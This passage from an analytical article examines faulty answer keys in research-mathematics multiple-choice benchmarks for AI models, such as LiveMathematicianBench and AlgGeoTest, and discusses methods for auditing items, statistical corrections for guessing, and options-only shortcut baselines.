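3. M # N contains all the loops of M, and for an aspherical M these need all n dimensions. So k = n, which leaves no room for the closed piece, and the metric is flat.

B is therefore true and stronger than the key. The paper did not state B, and a question writer who had only the theorem and the proof sketch could easily mistake it for an overstatement.

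### Keys that are false

In the knot item, the key fails for an unknotted loop on a sphere. The error was already in the theorem, which the item reproduces accurately. The May 22, 2026 version of *Crossing Numbers of Knots on Closed Surfaces* (Ozawa, 2026) requires the tunnel number t to be greater than the deficiency δ. It also gives a second example in which the old inequality fails, using knots that can be drawn on an ordinary torus without crossings. For these knots, t and δ are both 1, so the key becomes 0 ≥ 1.

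The corrected theorem also implies that distractor C, a lower bound of 2(t − δ) on the number of crossings, is true for every knot. If t is greater than δ, the theorem gives a stronger bound. Otherwise 2(t − δ) is zero or negative, and the number of crossings cannot be negative. C, the supposedly weaker statement, is therefore the only correct option.

The item about moving charged particles has the same outcome for a simpler reason. According to the key, there is a unique pair (f, φ), where f describes how the particles are distributed and φ is a potential whose slope determines the force on them. Only the slopes of φ appear in the equations and boundary conditions, so on a bounded region, adding 7 to φ gives a second solution. Analysts usually treat two such potentials as the same, and the paper probably follows this convention. But the item contrasts "a unique pair" with "at least one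 pair", and as worded only the second is true.

The hardest case is about the Clifford torus, a very symmetrical doughnut-shaped surface in the 3-sphere with area 2π². In *Quantitative Stability of the Clifford Torus as a Willmore Minimizer*, Bi and Zhou (2025) start with a smooth surface Σ that has at least one hole. They transform it by every conformal map of the 3-sphere (a map that preserves angles but can change sizes), then move each resulting surface inward and outward by every possible distance. The largest area in this family is at least 2π². According to the key, it equals 2π² if and only if Σ is the Clifford torus.

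The "only if" cannot be right. A conformal image of Σ gives the same family as Σ, up to rotation, because composing two conformal maps gives another conformal map. The largest area in the family is therefore the same. It is 2π² for the Clifford torus, so it is also 2π² for all the torus's conformal images, and many of those have a different shape.

Marques and Neves's proof of the Willmore conjecture, in *Min-Max theory and the Willmore conjecture* (2012), leads to the same conclusion. Marques explains in a survey, *Minimal surfaces* (2014), that no surface in the family has an area greater than the Willmore energy of Σ, which measures how much Σ bends. That energy is 2π² exactly when Σ is a conformal image of the Clifford torus. For such an image, the largest area is therefore both at least 2π² and at most 2π².

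In distractor E, equality holds whenever Σ is "conformally equivalent" to the Clifford torus. If this refers to conformal maps of the whole 3-sphere, as in the stem, E is true. The phrase can also mean that an angle-preserving map exists between the two surfaces alone, which the argument does not cover. The key is false under both meanings. Bi and Zhou include the words "up to a conformal transformation" when they state the Willmore conjecture, but those words are missing from the theorem the item is based on.

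The Fibonacci item has no correct option because its theorem is false. The proof sketch claims that the last few digits of a number determine the last few digits of its double. *Using finite automata to compute the base-b representation of the golden ratio* (Barnoff, Bright and Shallit, 2024) includes a table of powers of 2 in which 16 is 100100 and 32 is 1010100. Both end in 100, so under this rule every later power of 2 would also end in 100. But 64 = 55 + 8 + 1 is 100010001, which ends in 001.

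A flawed proof can still have a true conclusion, but this one does not. The argument uses the golden ratio φ, about 1.618, which is closely tied to Fibonacci digits:

1. If two numbers have the same last three Fibonacci digits, multiply each by φ and keep only the part after the decimal point. The results differ by less than 0.24, if we count 0.99 and 0.01 as close together.
2. Suppose the last three digits of the powers of 2 eventually repeated with period p. Then 2ⁿφ and 2ⁿ⁺ᵖφ would stay within 0.24 of each other in this sense for all large n.
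3. The gap between them doubles whenever n increases by 1. A gap that starts below 0.24 and is not zero must at some point land between 0.24 and 0.48, so the gap has to be exactly zero.
4. But then some whole number times φ is a whole number, which would make φ a fraction. It is irrational.

So the last three digits never settle into a repeating pattern. If we forbid a suitable three-digit ending, S is not ultimately periodic. All five options are then false, because each describes S as ultimately periodic.

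He and colleagues assume that each source theorem is correct when they argue that the distractors are false. This assumption is risky for papers that are only weeks or months old, and checking the distractors against the theorem cannot reveal an error in the theorem.

### "A stronger result can be proven"

The sentence that replaces the key in 85 items is true in nearly every item that has another true option, because any theorem becomes stronger if you add a proved fact that does not follow from it. For example, you could add to Mantel's theorem that every whole number is a sum of four squares. The sentence would therefore be true even if the full theorem were also an option. This is more or less what happened in the reciprocal-sum item, where B is the theorem and the same paper contains a stronger result for k = 3.

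The word "correct" is also ambiguous. If the stem asks for the strongest statement that holds, nothing stronger than the correct option can be proven. The sentence therefore makes sense only if "correct" means "true".

The sentence changes what "strongest" refers to. A solver can find the strongest of five options by comparing them with each other, but the sentence's wording requires comparing them with everything mathematicians could prove, and that larger collection has no strongest statement.

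He and colleagues want the model to notice that the weakened option is true and then infer that more follows from the assumptions. A more specific sentence could test this, such as "The bound n²/3 is true, and it remains true with some constant smaller than 1/3" in the Mantel item. A solver can prove or disprove that sentence, and adding an unrelated fact to the theorem would not make the sentence true.

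## How do test makers check that exactly one option is right?

The answer key for a five-option question is fair only if someone has checked that the marked option is right and the other four are wrong. Test makers use human reviewers, panels of language models and statistics on past answers, often together.

### Review by people

LiveMathematicianBench reports a human review of all 177 of its items. Reviewers checked whether each item reproduces its theorem faithfully, makes sense without the source paper, and has only one right answer. They also judged the quality of the wrong options. For the earlier stages of the pipeline, they sampled about ten cases from each of the thirteen logical forms. They assumed that the source theorems were true, and the paper describes the review as quality control, not "independent verification of every source-paper claim".

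A review like this can catch garbled notation, a missing definition or a wrong option that repeats the correct answer. But at least seven of the 13 printed items passed it even though the answer marked correct is false or a second answer is defensible. Four of the seven have faults in their wording or options, which the reviewers had set out to check. The other three (on knots, the Clifford torus and Fibonacci digits) are based on source theorems that are false as stated, and the reviewers had not set out to check whether the theorems were true.

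Reviewers may have missed that D is true in the cubic-field item partly because they started from labels written by the same model that writes the distractors. It is easier to agree with a label than to work out from scratch whether an option is false. The model labeled C as true but weaker and B, D and E as false, and for D it added the note "threshold k/2 replaced by (k+1)/2". He and colleagues use these labels together with human expertise to argue that the item is valid, but the note only records an edit, and an edited theorem can still be true.

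In a stricter review, the reviewer solves the item without seeing the key. GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per item, includes only items that two independent experts answered correctly (Land and Bikel, 2026, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*). If an item has two right options, there is a fair chance that one of the experts will pick the one that isn't in the key. If the item is based on a theorem from last month, though, only a handful of people may be able to solve it in a reasonable time.

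Models can do some of the reading. The pipeline in *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step* (2025) looks for errors in each condition of a question, then for conflicts between conditions, then for missing conditions. The paper also introduces a set of 2,147 problems, with a validity label for each step, for measuring how well such checks work. A search for missing conditions might have caught the missing value of κ in the cubic-field stem, but it would not reveal that two options are equivalent.

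### Disagreement among models

The professors who wrote CompMath-MCQ used models to decide which of their questions to reread. Raimondi and colleagues gave every question to eight models and computed three numbers:

- The *error rate* is the share of models that missed the question.
- The *wrong-answer consensus* is the share of those models that chose the most popular wrong option. If six models miss a question and five of them choose B, the consensus is 5/6.
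- A binomial test gives the probability of so many misses if each model had merely its usual chance of failing.

Many wrong answers on the same option suggest that the answer key is wrong or the question is ambiguous. The professors reread every flagged question and corrected or removed the faulty ones. They do not report how many they flagged or changed, so readers can't tell from the paper how often the original questions were faulty.

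The eight models answer about 85% of the questions correctly on average. At their reported accuracies, four or more of them would miss a sound question about 2% of the time, and five or more about 0.2% of the time. The binomial test flags a question when the probability of so many models missing a sound question is below 1%, which means at least five models must miss it.

The same test would flag nothing on research mathematics. The eight model settings in LiveMathematicianBench's results score between 22.0% and 43.5%. If they failed independently at those rates, all eight would miss a given item about 3% of the time, which is not rare enough for the test to flag the item. Agreement on the same wrong option would still provide some information, but a good distractor also produces such agreement.

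At any level of mathematics, this method misses a wrong answer key if the models choose the same wrong option, and a second right answer if few models choose it.

### Twelve votes on every statement

In Proof2Hybrid, the pipeline behind AlgGeoTest, models vote on each statement separately. Peng and colleagues started with 1,100 definitions and proofs from a reference work on algebraic geometry. Four models judged each one three times, and the pipeline kept it if at least 8 of the 12 verdicts were "correct".

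Five other models then wrote six altered versions each, of which the pipeline picked two at random. For example, one altered proof replaces "Noetherian", a finiteness condition, with the weaker "locally Noetherian" and then applies a result that requires the full condition. The four judges voted on the altered versions in the same way, and the pipeline kept those that received 7 to 10 "false" verdicts out of 12.

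The upper limit removes distractors whose flaws are too easy to see. A distractor survives only if it gets at most 10 votes for "false", so if it really is false, at least two verdicts on it were wrong.

The lower limit removes statements that may not be false. An alteration can leave a statement true, make it ambiguous, or make it depend on a theorem that the text does not include. Peng and colleagues observed that when a model finds no inconsistency, it tends to label the statement correct instead of guessing, so such statements get few votes for "false".

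Voting works well against random errors. If a statement is true and each verdict has an independent 20% chance of calling it false, the chance of 7 to 10 such verdicts is about 0.4%. But if something in the statement misleads all four judges, so that each verdict is wrong 60% of the time, the chance rises to about 65%. The pipeline will then probably use a true statement as a distractor, and a better model that recognizes it as true will lose the point.

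If a shared mistake makes all 12 verdicts wrong, the upper limit happens to remove the statement. The judges can also miss a real flaw in an altered statement. They will then call it correct, and the pipeline will discard a sound distractor that would have been very hard. The same weakness affects the original statements. Peng and colleagues note that a model that cannot follow a proof usually passes it. They welcome this because it keeps difficult material in the test, but the vote would also not catch a subtle error in the source. This matters less for an established reference work than for a newly posted paper.

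### Small error rates add up

Expert mathematicians then audited every question in AlgGeoTest. They found that over 98.75% of the distractors were false and plausible, and that over 95% of the questions had no bad distractor.

These figures agree. Each question has four distractors, and if each is sound with probability 0.9875, independently of the others, all four are sound with probability 0.9875⁴ ≈ 0.951. So if one distractor in 80 is faulty, about one question in 20 has at least one faulty distractor.

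The same calculation for other tests gives the share of items with at least one bad distractor:

| Error rate per distractor | Three options | Five options | Ten options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 8.6% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 18.5% | 37.0% |
| 10% | 19.0% | 34.4% | 61.3% |

For 99% of five-option items to be free of bad distractors, only about one distractor in 400 can be bad. A reviewer who is right about 95% of distractors would leave nearly a fifth of the items faulty if nobody else checked them. These figures don't include errors in the key.

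### Audits of finished tests

Once many models have taken a test, test makers can use their answers to find bad items. *Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty together, using only the record of who answered what correctly. On a sound item, the chance of a correct answer should rise with ability.

Land and Bikel looked for items on which more able models agree with the answer key less often. They fitted two curves to the answers on each item, one in which the most able models almost always agree with the key and one in which they almost never do. If the second curve fits better, the item is suspect. They applied this method to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. In four of the benchmarks, the task is to pick the best of several chatbot responses. The other three are GPQA Diamond and multiple-choice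 versions of two mathematics sets, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

The method flagged 874 items. GPT-5.4, an AI model, judged the keys after reading other models' arguments for and against each one. Leaving aside items where the choice was a matter of taste, it judged the key wrong in 95% of the 200 most suspicious items. It judged 81% of all 874 to be either wrong or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of unflagged items. Land and Bikel reviewed only the most suspicious items by hand.

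Few of the flags were on mathematics items, with 21 among the 4,894 MATH items and 5 among the 1,317 GSM8K items. The hand review covered 16 of the flagged MATH items, and each had two options that gave the same answer in different notation, such as 20 and 20%. The people who added the options had already run a computer algebra program to remove such duplicates.

The GSM8K errors came from the original answers. One question asks how many apples Marin and Nancy eat in 30 days if each eats 4 a day. The option marked correct is 150, and the actual answer, 240, is not among the options.

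Another error arose when options were added to a question. The question asks how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along its curved path, and the correct answer is 209.1 meters. MMLU-Pro turned it into a ten-option item with 198.7 marked as correct, although 209.1 was also an option. JudgeBench, one of the benchmarks in the audit, then copied the item with the wrong answer key.

The results on GPQA Diamond are less encouraging for research mathematics. The method flagged six of its 165 items, and Land and Bikel counted all six as false alarms, because non-experts cannot judge the questions and experts had already checked them. On such items, weak models guess almost at random while stronger ones settle on the same plausible wrong answer. A wrong answer key produces the same pattern, and a good distractor in a research item could easily produce it too. Land and Bikel therefore treat a flag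 as a reason to review an item, not as a correction.

The method also needs many models to be accurate. When it used all 114 models, 98% of its top 100 flags were right, but this fell to 71% when it used seven, which is about how many models have published scores on LiveMathematicianBench.

Stanford AI Lab describes a similar audit with simpler statistics, such as the correlation between success on one question and the total score. The correlation is negative when strong models tend to miss a question and weak ones tend to get it right, which should not happen on a sound test. Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where the method worked best, they confirmed that 84% of those questions were invalid.

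Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, checked answer keys using the probability that a model gives to each option. They took 1,000 questions from each of four general tests (MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA) and replaced every option except the key with the name of a city. This should make the key obvious, and the average accuracy of three small models on MMLU rose from 60.2% to 98.6%. If models still reject the key, something may be wrong with it.

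This left 30 items for people to review, and 21 were false alarms. Fifteen of these were "all of these except" questions, to which any city is a correct answer, and in the other six a city happened to be plausible. The reviewers kept the remaining nine items as possible faults, including three wrong answer keys. Song and Park could compare their flags with expert labels for 373 of the MMLU questions. The experts had found nine faulty questions, and the flags included two of them.

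The method has a more basic problem as a check for uniqueness, because replacing a distractor that is also correct with "Lisbon" removes the fault. Song and Park also measured how evenly each model spreads its remaining probability over the options it did not choose. An even spread could mean that several options compete. But models hardly agreed on which items had an even spread, so Song and Park use the measure only to describe whole tests.

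### How common are faulty items?

For MMLU, 14 experts checked 5,700 questions and estimated that 6.49% contain errors. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so this rate is not specific to mathematics.

GSM8K is purely mathematical, but its original questions have no answer options. Stanford AI Lab gives its error rate as up to 5%, but also counts 88 invalid questions in a set of 997, which is 8.8%. After the set was revised, DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest place to second-highest. Even a low error rate can matter a lot when the best models miss only a few questions, because most of those misses may be due to errors in the test.

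Many of the faults in GSM8K could not occur in a multiple-choice test. When people inspected its first 100 questions, they judged about 30 invalid, 93% of them because of failures in the marking program, which might, for example, accept "4" but not "$4.00". Only about two of the 100 had an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key. Having the model answer with a letter avoids the marking problem, although the duplicate options in MATH show that notation can also cause faults in multiple-choice tests.

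Many errors can remain in a test after a public search for them, as Humanity's Last Exam shows. Phan and colleagues invited people to report faulty questions, removed those correctly reported by March 2025, and finalized a set of 2,500. *HLE-Verified* describes a later revision of the exam, on which the scores of seven models rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on questions whose text or answer had been wrong.

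If the gains came only from those questions, then those questions made up between a sixth and a third of the exam. This rough estimate does not separate mathematics from other subjects, or multiple-choice questions from the majority that require a written answer.

### What would a formal check need?

A computer can check a proof of the key and a disproof of each distractor, if someone writes them in Lean. For the Mantel item, someone would have to prove that a graph with n vertices and no triangles has at most n²/4 edges. Options B, D and E already have small counterexamples, which a program can check immediately.

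Option C, the bound n²/3, is harder to rule out. It is true, so the test maker cannot disprove it and has to show that it is weaker than A. In ordinary logic, any two true statements imply each other, so a proof checker cannot rank A above C just by testing whether one implies the other.

One solution is to change the stem to ask for the smallest number c such that every triangle-free graph with n points has at most cn² edges. Test makers then have to prove the bound for the key, c = 1/4, and give a graph that reaches it. Together these rule out every other value, so the distractors don't need separate disproofs. However, a question whose answer is a single number hardly needs options.

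A formal check would have stopped the items whose source theorems are false, because nobody could have proved their keys. It would not catch a bad translation from English into Lean. For example, a Lean version of the item about charged particles could treat two potentials as the same if they differ by a constant. The proof of uniqueness could then be valid even though the English item was still wrong.

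LiveMathematicianBench, CompMath-MCQ and AlgGeoTest all rely on people and models instead of formalizing the problems. Peng and colleagues object that formalizing problems takes extensive human effort, but this is less of an obstacle now that software can do much of the translation. At $50 per statement, translating all five options of 177 items would cost about $44,000.

Proving and disproving the statements is the harder part. For the item about sums of reciprocals, nobody knows whether distractor E is false. A test maker who insisted on disproofs would have to drop E and keep only distractors with known counterexamples. Some of those counterexamples would be easy for a model to find, which would make the items easier.

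An easier check is to try every option, including the key, on the smallest cases. The unknotted loop shows that the key in the knot item is false, and the first few powers of 2 show the error in the Fibonacci item's proof sketch.

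## What does guessing score, and how should results be corrected for it?

Guessing earns some credit even on a test without faulty items. The *chance baseline* is the average score of a test-taker who picks at random. If an item has k options and one correct answer, a random pick is right with probability 1/k, so the baseline for five options is 20%. On the 177 items of LiveMathematicianBench, that is an average of 35.4 correct answers. A model that always answers B also averages 20%, because the test's script shuffles the options.

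When items have different numbers of options, the guessing baseline is the average of 1/k over all items, where k is the number of options in an item. About a quarter of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam have five or more options, and the rest ask for a written answer. If blind guesses at written answers are never correct, blind guessing on the whole exam scores at most about 5% on average.

### Correcting a score for lucky guesses

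Suppose a model knows the answers to a share c of the items and guesses blindly on all the others. It then gets 1/k of those others right, so its accuracy A is

A = c + (1 − c)/k.

Solving for c gives the usual correction for guessing:

c = (A − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k).

A score at the chance baseline becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in the April 2026 paper by He and colleagues, scored 43.5% (77 of 177 items). Correcting for guessing gives (0.435 − 0.2)/0.8, or about 29%. A model that knows 52 answers and guesses the other 125 will get about 25 of those right, for a total of 77.

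| Model setting | Right, of 177 | Score | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high effort) | 77 | 43.5% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 74 | 41.8% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (medium effort) | 73 | 41.2% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 63 | 35.6% | 19.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 62 | 35.0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 51 | 28.8% | 11.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 45 | 25.4% | 6.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 39 | 22.0% | 2.5% |

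Correcting for guessing never changes the order of models on a test where every item has the same number of options, but it does change how far apart they look. Gemini's raw score is twice MiniMax's, but its corrected score is more than eleven times MiniMax's.

Correcting for guessing also matters when comparing tests with different numbers of options. A raw score of 40% corrects to 10% on a test with three options, 25% with five and 33% with ten.

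Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, also use the formula in reverse, adding the expected gain from guessing to a model's free-response score (its score when it sees no options). If a model can answer 30% of the questions without options, guessing among five options on the rest should bring its score to 30% + 70%/5 = 44%. Only a score above 44% would suggest that the options helped in some way beyond guessing.

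### Test-takers who know something

The correction assumes that a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses at random, with equal chances, among all the options. On research items, a solver can often rule out some options without knowing the answer. In the Mantel item, someone who tries a ring of five points and a star with ten can rule out options D and E. A guess among the remaining three is right one time in three, instead of the one in five that the correction assumes.

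A model that could only rule out two options on every item, and guessed among the other three, would average 33.3%. Its score under the formula would imply that it knows a sixth of the answers, although it knows none.

So there is more than one way to reach 43.5%. The model may know 52 answers and have no idea about the other 125. But a model that never knows the answer, and can rule out three options on 60% of the items and two on the rest, would average about 43% too. (It might rule them out by mathematics or through cues in the wording.)

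The assumption can also fail in the other direction, because a good distractor attracts solvers who half understand the theorem. If a model is right on only one in ten of the items it doesn't know, it has to know about 37% of the answers to score 43.5%. The corrected 29% is therefore a rescaled score and shouldn't be read as the share of theorems Gemini understood.

### How much does luck vary?

Few guessers get exactly the average score. On n items with k options each, the number of right guesses has a standard deviation of √(n × 1/k × (1 − 1/k)). About two thirds of guessers score within one standard deviation of the average, and about 95% within two.

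This matters most for the 85 items in which the pipeline replaced the key with the sentence about a stronger result. Guessing gives 17 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(85 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 3.7. Gemini got 15 right, or 17.6%, which He and colleagues describe as "below the 20% random baseline". It is below by only about half a standard deviation, and a blind guesser would do that badly or worse about 35% of the time. The result therefore can't be distinguished from guessing, and it isn't evidence that something pulled the model below chance. Luck would be an unlikely explanation if Gemini had got about 10 right, because guessing gives 10 or fewer only about 3% of the time.

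This doesn't show that Gemini was guessing, because it may have got some items right without guessing and been misled by distractors on others. The drop from the ordinary items, where it got 62 of 92 right, is far too large to be due to luck. When the researchers gave it the proof sketches, it got 28 of the 85 right, three standard deviations above chance.

GPT-5.4 at high effort answered 26 of the 85 questions correctly (30.6%) without sketches. That is about 2.4 standard deviations above the average score from guessing, and a single guesser would do at least that well about 1.3% of the time.

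On the full set of 177 items, the number of right answers from guessing has a standard deviation of 5.3. MiniMax-M2.5's 39 right answers are less than one standard deviation above the baseline of 35.4, so its corrected score of 2.5% could easily be due to chance. Higher scores are also uncertain. If the items are a random sample of such questions, Gemini's 43.5% has a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points, which the correction raises to 4.7. The three-item difference between Gemini and GPT-5.4 is therefore too small to show which is better.

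Scores on smaller groups of items are noisier still. He and colleagues break the scores down by the logical form of the theorem, and merge forms with fewer than ten items into one group. On a form with ten items, a blind guesser gets at least 40% right about one time in eight. They also call performance "unstable" across months, because several models did best on the January 2026 papers and worse on the February ones. With an average of about 44 items a month, chance alone moves the monthly score of a model that gets 40% right overall by about 7 points in either direction, so swings of that size need no other explanation.

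### Two true statements out of six

In AlgGeoTest, the algebraic geometry test by Peng and colleagues, a model has to pick the two correct statements out of six. There are 15 possible pairs, so a blind guess succeeds 1 time in 15, or 6.7%, if both choices have to be correct.

Giving half credit for one correct choice raises the average score from guessing from 1/15 to 1/3. Of the 15 possible pairs, one contains both true statements, eight contain exactly one, and six contain neither, so the average is 1/15 + ½ × 8/15 = 1/3.

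Peng and colleagues define both ways of marking, which they call "tight" and "loose". The scores they print for eleven models must come from tight marking. Eight are below a third, and the lowest, DeepSeek-V3's 7.7%, would be about 18 standard deviations below the half-credit baseline but is an ordinary result for a guesser under tight marking. Ten of the eleven scores also correspond to a whole number of the 456 questions, which would be an odd coincidence if models could earn half points.

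The baseline is so low that correcting for guessing hardly matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, the best, falls from 61.4% to 58.6%. Partial knowledge still makes guessing easier, because a model that is sure of one true statement has a one in five chance of guessing the other.

For models that had not been trained to follow instructions, Peng and colleagues used ordinary multiple-choice questions with varying numbers of options. They weighted each question in proportion to its number of options, so that a random guess earned the same expected points on every question. A question with six options counted twice as much as one with three.

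### The best of many guessers

The chance baseline is the expected score of one guesser who takes the test once. Researchers often try several prompts, settings or models and report the best result. The best of several guessers scores higher on average than a single guesser. On a single five-option item, two guessers both miss with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the better of the two scores 36% on average.

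Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, show how to calculate the average best score among several random guessers on a test of any length. If F(x) is the probability that one guesser gets at most x items right, the probability that t independent guessers all get at most x right is F(x)^t. The average best score follows from these probabilities. On 100 items with two options, the best of ten guessers averages 57.5%, compared with 50% for a single guesser. On 1,000 such items, it takes more than 10,000 guessers for the best score to average 57.5%.

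They then tested six small language models on 16 tasks. For each combination, they tried up to 200 selections of worked examples in the prompt and kept the best score. Of 288 best scores, 255 beat the ordinary chance baseline. But 56 of those (22%) did not beat the average best score of a group of random guessers, one for each selection tried.

The same calculation applies to the 85 items with the replaced key, on which He and colleagues compare eight model settings. The best of eight blind guessers gets about 22 right on average (26%) and gets at least 26 right about 10% of the time. GPT-5.4's 26 correct answers, the highest of the eight results, are therefore less impressive than they would be if only one setting had been tested. However, GPT-5.4 at medium effort got 25 right. Two or more of eight guessers get at least 25 only about 1.5% of the time, so the model was probably above chance.

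The stronger baseline applies only to the items used to pick the winning prompt. If that prompt is then tested once on new items, its baseline is 1/k again. Yauney and Mimno found that their baseline was also better than the ordinary one at predicting whether a prompt would beat chance on new items.

Guessing inflates scores much more if a tester counts an item as solved when any of several attempts is right. With eight attempts per item, a blind guesser would solve 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, of a five-option test. LiveMathematicianBench uses the first answer as its main result, so its guessing baseline stays at 20%.

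### Penalties and credit for blanks

Exams for people often discourage guessing through the marking. One common rule gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank, and deducts 1/(k − 1) of a point for a wrong answer. The total is

right − wrong/(k − 1).

With five options, a blind guess gains one point a fifth of the time and loses a quarter of a point otherwise, so it averages zero. For a test-taker who leaves no blanks, this scoring is equivalent to the correction for guessing. Gemini's 77 right and 100 wrong answers give a score of 77 − 100/4 = 52.

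Test-takers who know the rule in advance behave differently, because they can choose to leave a question blank. Under this rule, blind guessing does not change the expected score, but guessing still raises it for anyone who can rule out even one wrong option.

The American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), a series of contests for school students, score their two senior contests so that a blind guess earns less on average than a blank. The instructions in AoPS Wiki's *2025 AMC 12A Problems* give 6 points for a right answer, 1.5 for a blank and 0 for a wrong answer on each of 25 five-option questions. A blind guess therefore averages 6/5 = 1.2 points. Ruling out one wrong option raises the average to 1.5, the same as a blank, and ruling out two raises it to 2.

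A blank used to earn 2.5 points, so guessing raised a student's expected score only after ruling out three options. A student with 11 right answers and 14 blanks got 101 points, compared with 87 under the present rule. The organizers lowered the credit to stop students from qualifying for the next round with mostly blank papers.

Deducting points for wrong answers is nearly equivalent to giving credit for blanks. Adding a quarter of a point per question to the "right minus a quarter of wrong" rule makes a wrong answer worth 0, a blank 0.25 and a right answer 1.25, and nobody's rank changes. A blank is then worth a fifth of a right answer, compared with a quarter on the AMC. The contest itself switched from deductions to credit for blanks in the 1980s and based a question on the change. *1986 AMC 12 Problem 12*, from LIVE by Po-Shen Loh, gives a student's totals under both rules, from which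 solvers must work out how many questions he left blank.

Tests of AI models rarely discourage guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) looks at ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, give no credit for "I don't know". On those nine, a model can gain marks by guessing but cannot lose any.

LiveMathematicianBench gives no credit for blanks either, and its script makes it hard to leave one. If a model doesn't box a letter, the script takes the last standalone capital from A to E as the answer, so "I can't decide between A and C" counts as C.

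*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question itself. A model should answer only if its confidence is above t, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For a question with k options, setting t = 1/k gives the 1/(k − 1) penalty of the older exams. With t = 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points.

A high threshold would help distinguish between the two explanations of a score like 43.5%. At a 90% threshold, a model that can answer 52 items without guessing would answer those 52 and leave the rest blank, while one that can only narrow the choice to two or three options would leave every item blank and score zero.

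This works only if models can judge how sure they are. After GPT-4's initial training, the probabilities it assigned internally to the letters A to D on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but they matched less well after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones may behave differently.

At least one recent test outside mathematics does penalize wrong answers. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) scores systems that answer questions from a collection of documents, with +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Answering is worthwhile only for a system that is at least 80% sure. The systems aren't told the rule, so the test measures how readily they decline in ordinary use. Stating the rule seems fairer for comparing models at mathematics, since a model can't sensibly decide when to guess without being told the penalty.

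### Guessing without options

Removing the options makes correct guesses rarer, by an amount that depends on the question. RealMath's question with the answer α = ±i is still quite easy to guess, because ±i is one of the first things to try when a problem asks for special complex numbers. On a blog about olympiad mathematics, vEnhance notes that short answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems are also typically easy to guess and hard to prove. Guessing does no harm there because people grade the proofs.

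The answers in FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems written by mathematicians, are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, says the chance of guessing one without doing the mathematics must be below 1%, so guessing on 300 problems would yield fewer than three correct answers on average. A contributor writes in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that each answer in the hardest tier had to be a single exact number of at least 20 digits or so, which a blind guess has essentially no chance of matching.

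Subtracting a baseline can't correct scores for educated guesses, because nobody knows in advance how often such guesses succeed. A model could, for instance, work out a few small cases, spot a pattern and have a computer apply it to the large case in the question. If the pattern holds, even a 20-digit answer will be right, though the model has proved nothing. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) objects that tests such as FrontierMath require no argument for the answer, and cites earlier evidence that models often reach right answers through wrong reasoning.

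## Can a model pick the right option without doing the mathematics?

A test-taker who does no mathematics can often beat random guessing, because the options and patterns across the test may reveal the answer. The *blind baseline* is the best score possible using only such clues. For LiveMathematicianBench it is at least 58%, compared with 20% for random guessing, and most of the difference comes from one sentence that its makers added to prevent shortcuts.

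### Hiding the question

The simplest way to look for clues is to show a model the options without the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on one part of each benchmark to choose the right option from the options alone, then tested it on another part. The last column applies the usual correction for guessing to their results.

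| Benchmark | Options | Random guess | Options-only score | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | up to 10 | about 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 51% | 46% |

MMMU-Pro's questions are about images, and the model received neither the images nor the questions. None of the five is a mathematics test, although MMLU and MMLU-Pro include some mathematics.

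The corrected options-only score rose from 19% on MMLU to 34% on MMLU-Pro, for which GPT-4 Turbo wrote additional wrong options to make the test harder. This rise is the most relevant result for research mathematics, because LiveMathematicianBench's options are machine-written too. On another version of MMLU, for which a language model wrote the questions and all the options, the trained model scored 61%. Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written options make it easier to pick the right answer from the options alone.

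Removing the clues is difficult. HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, was so easy to answer from the options that other researchers selected a cleaner subset, GoldenSwag. Models that simply received the options in a prompt did worse on the subset, as intended, but the trained model scored 93% on it, compared with its 87% on the original.

Raman and colleagues also hid the questions, but did no training. They gave 27 models only the options and let them reason about which one was right. Most models beat random guessing, and the best, Qwen3-32B, did so by 13 percentage points. Every reasoning model (one trained to write out its thinking before it answers) did better than every non-reasoning model.

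Two of Raman and colleagues' 15 benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, consist of mathematics problems that originally had no options. The wrong options came from incorrect answers that 60 models had given. Raman and colleagues report no separate options-only scores for these two, but they note that scores below chance occurred mostly on benchmarks made by adding options to free-response questions. This gives some support to using models' own errors as distractors, but it doesn't prove that such options are free of clues. A model that reliably scores below chance is responding to a real difference between right and wrong options but favouring the wrong ones, and training could teach it to favour the right ones.

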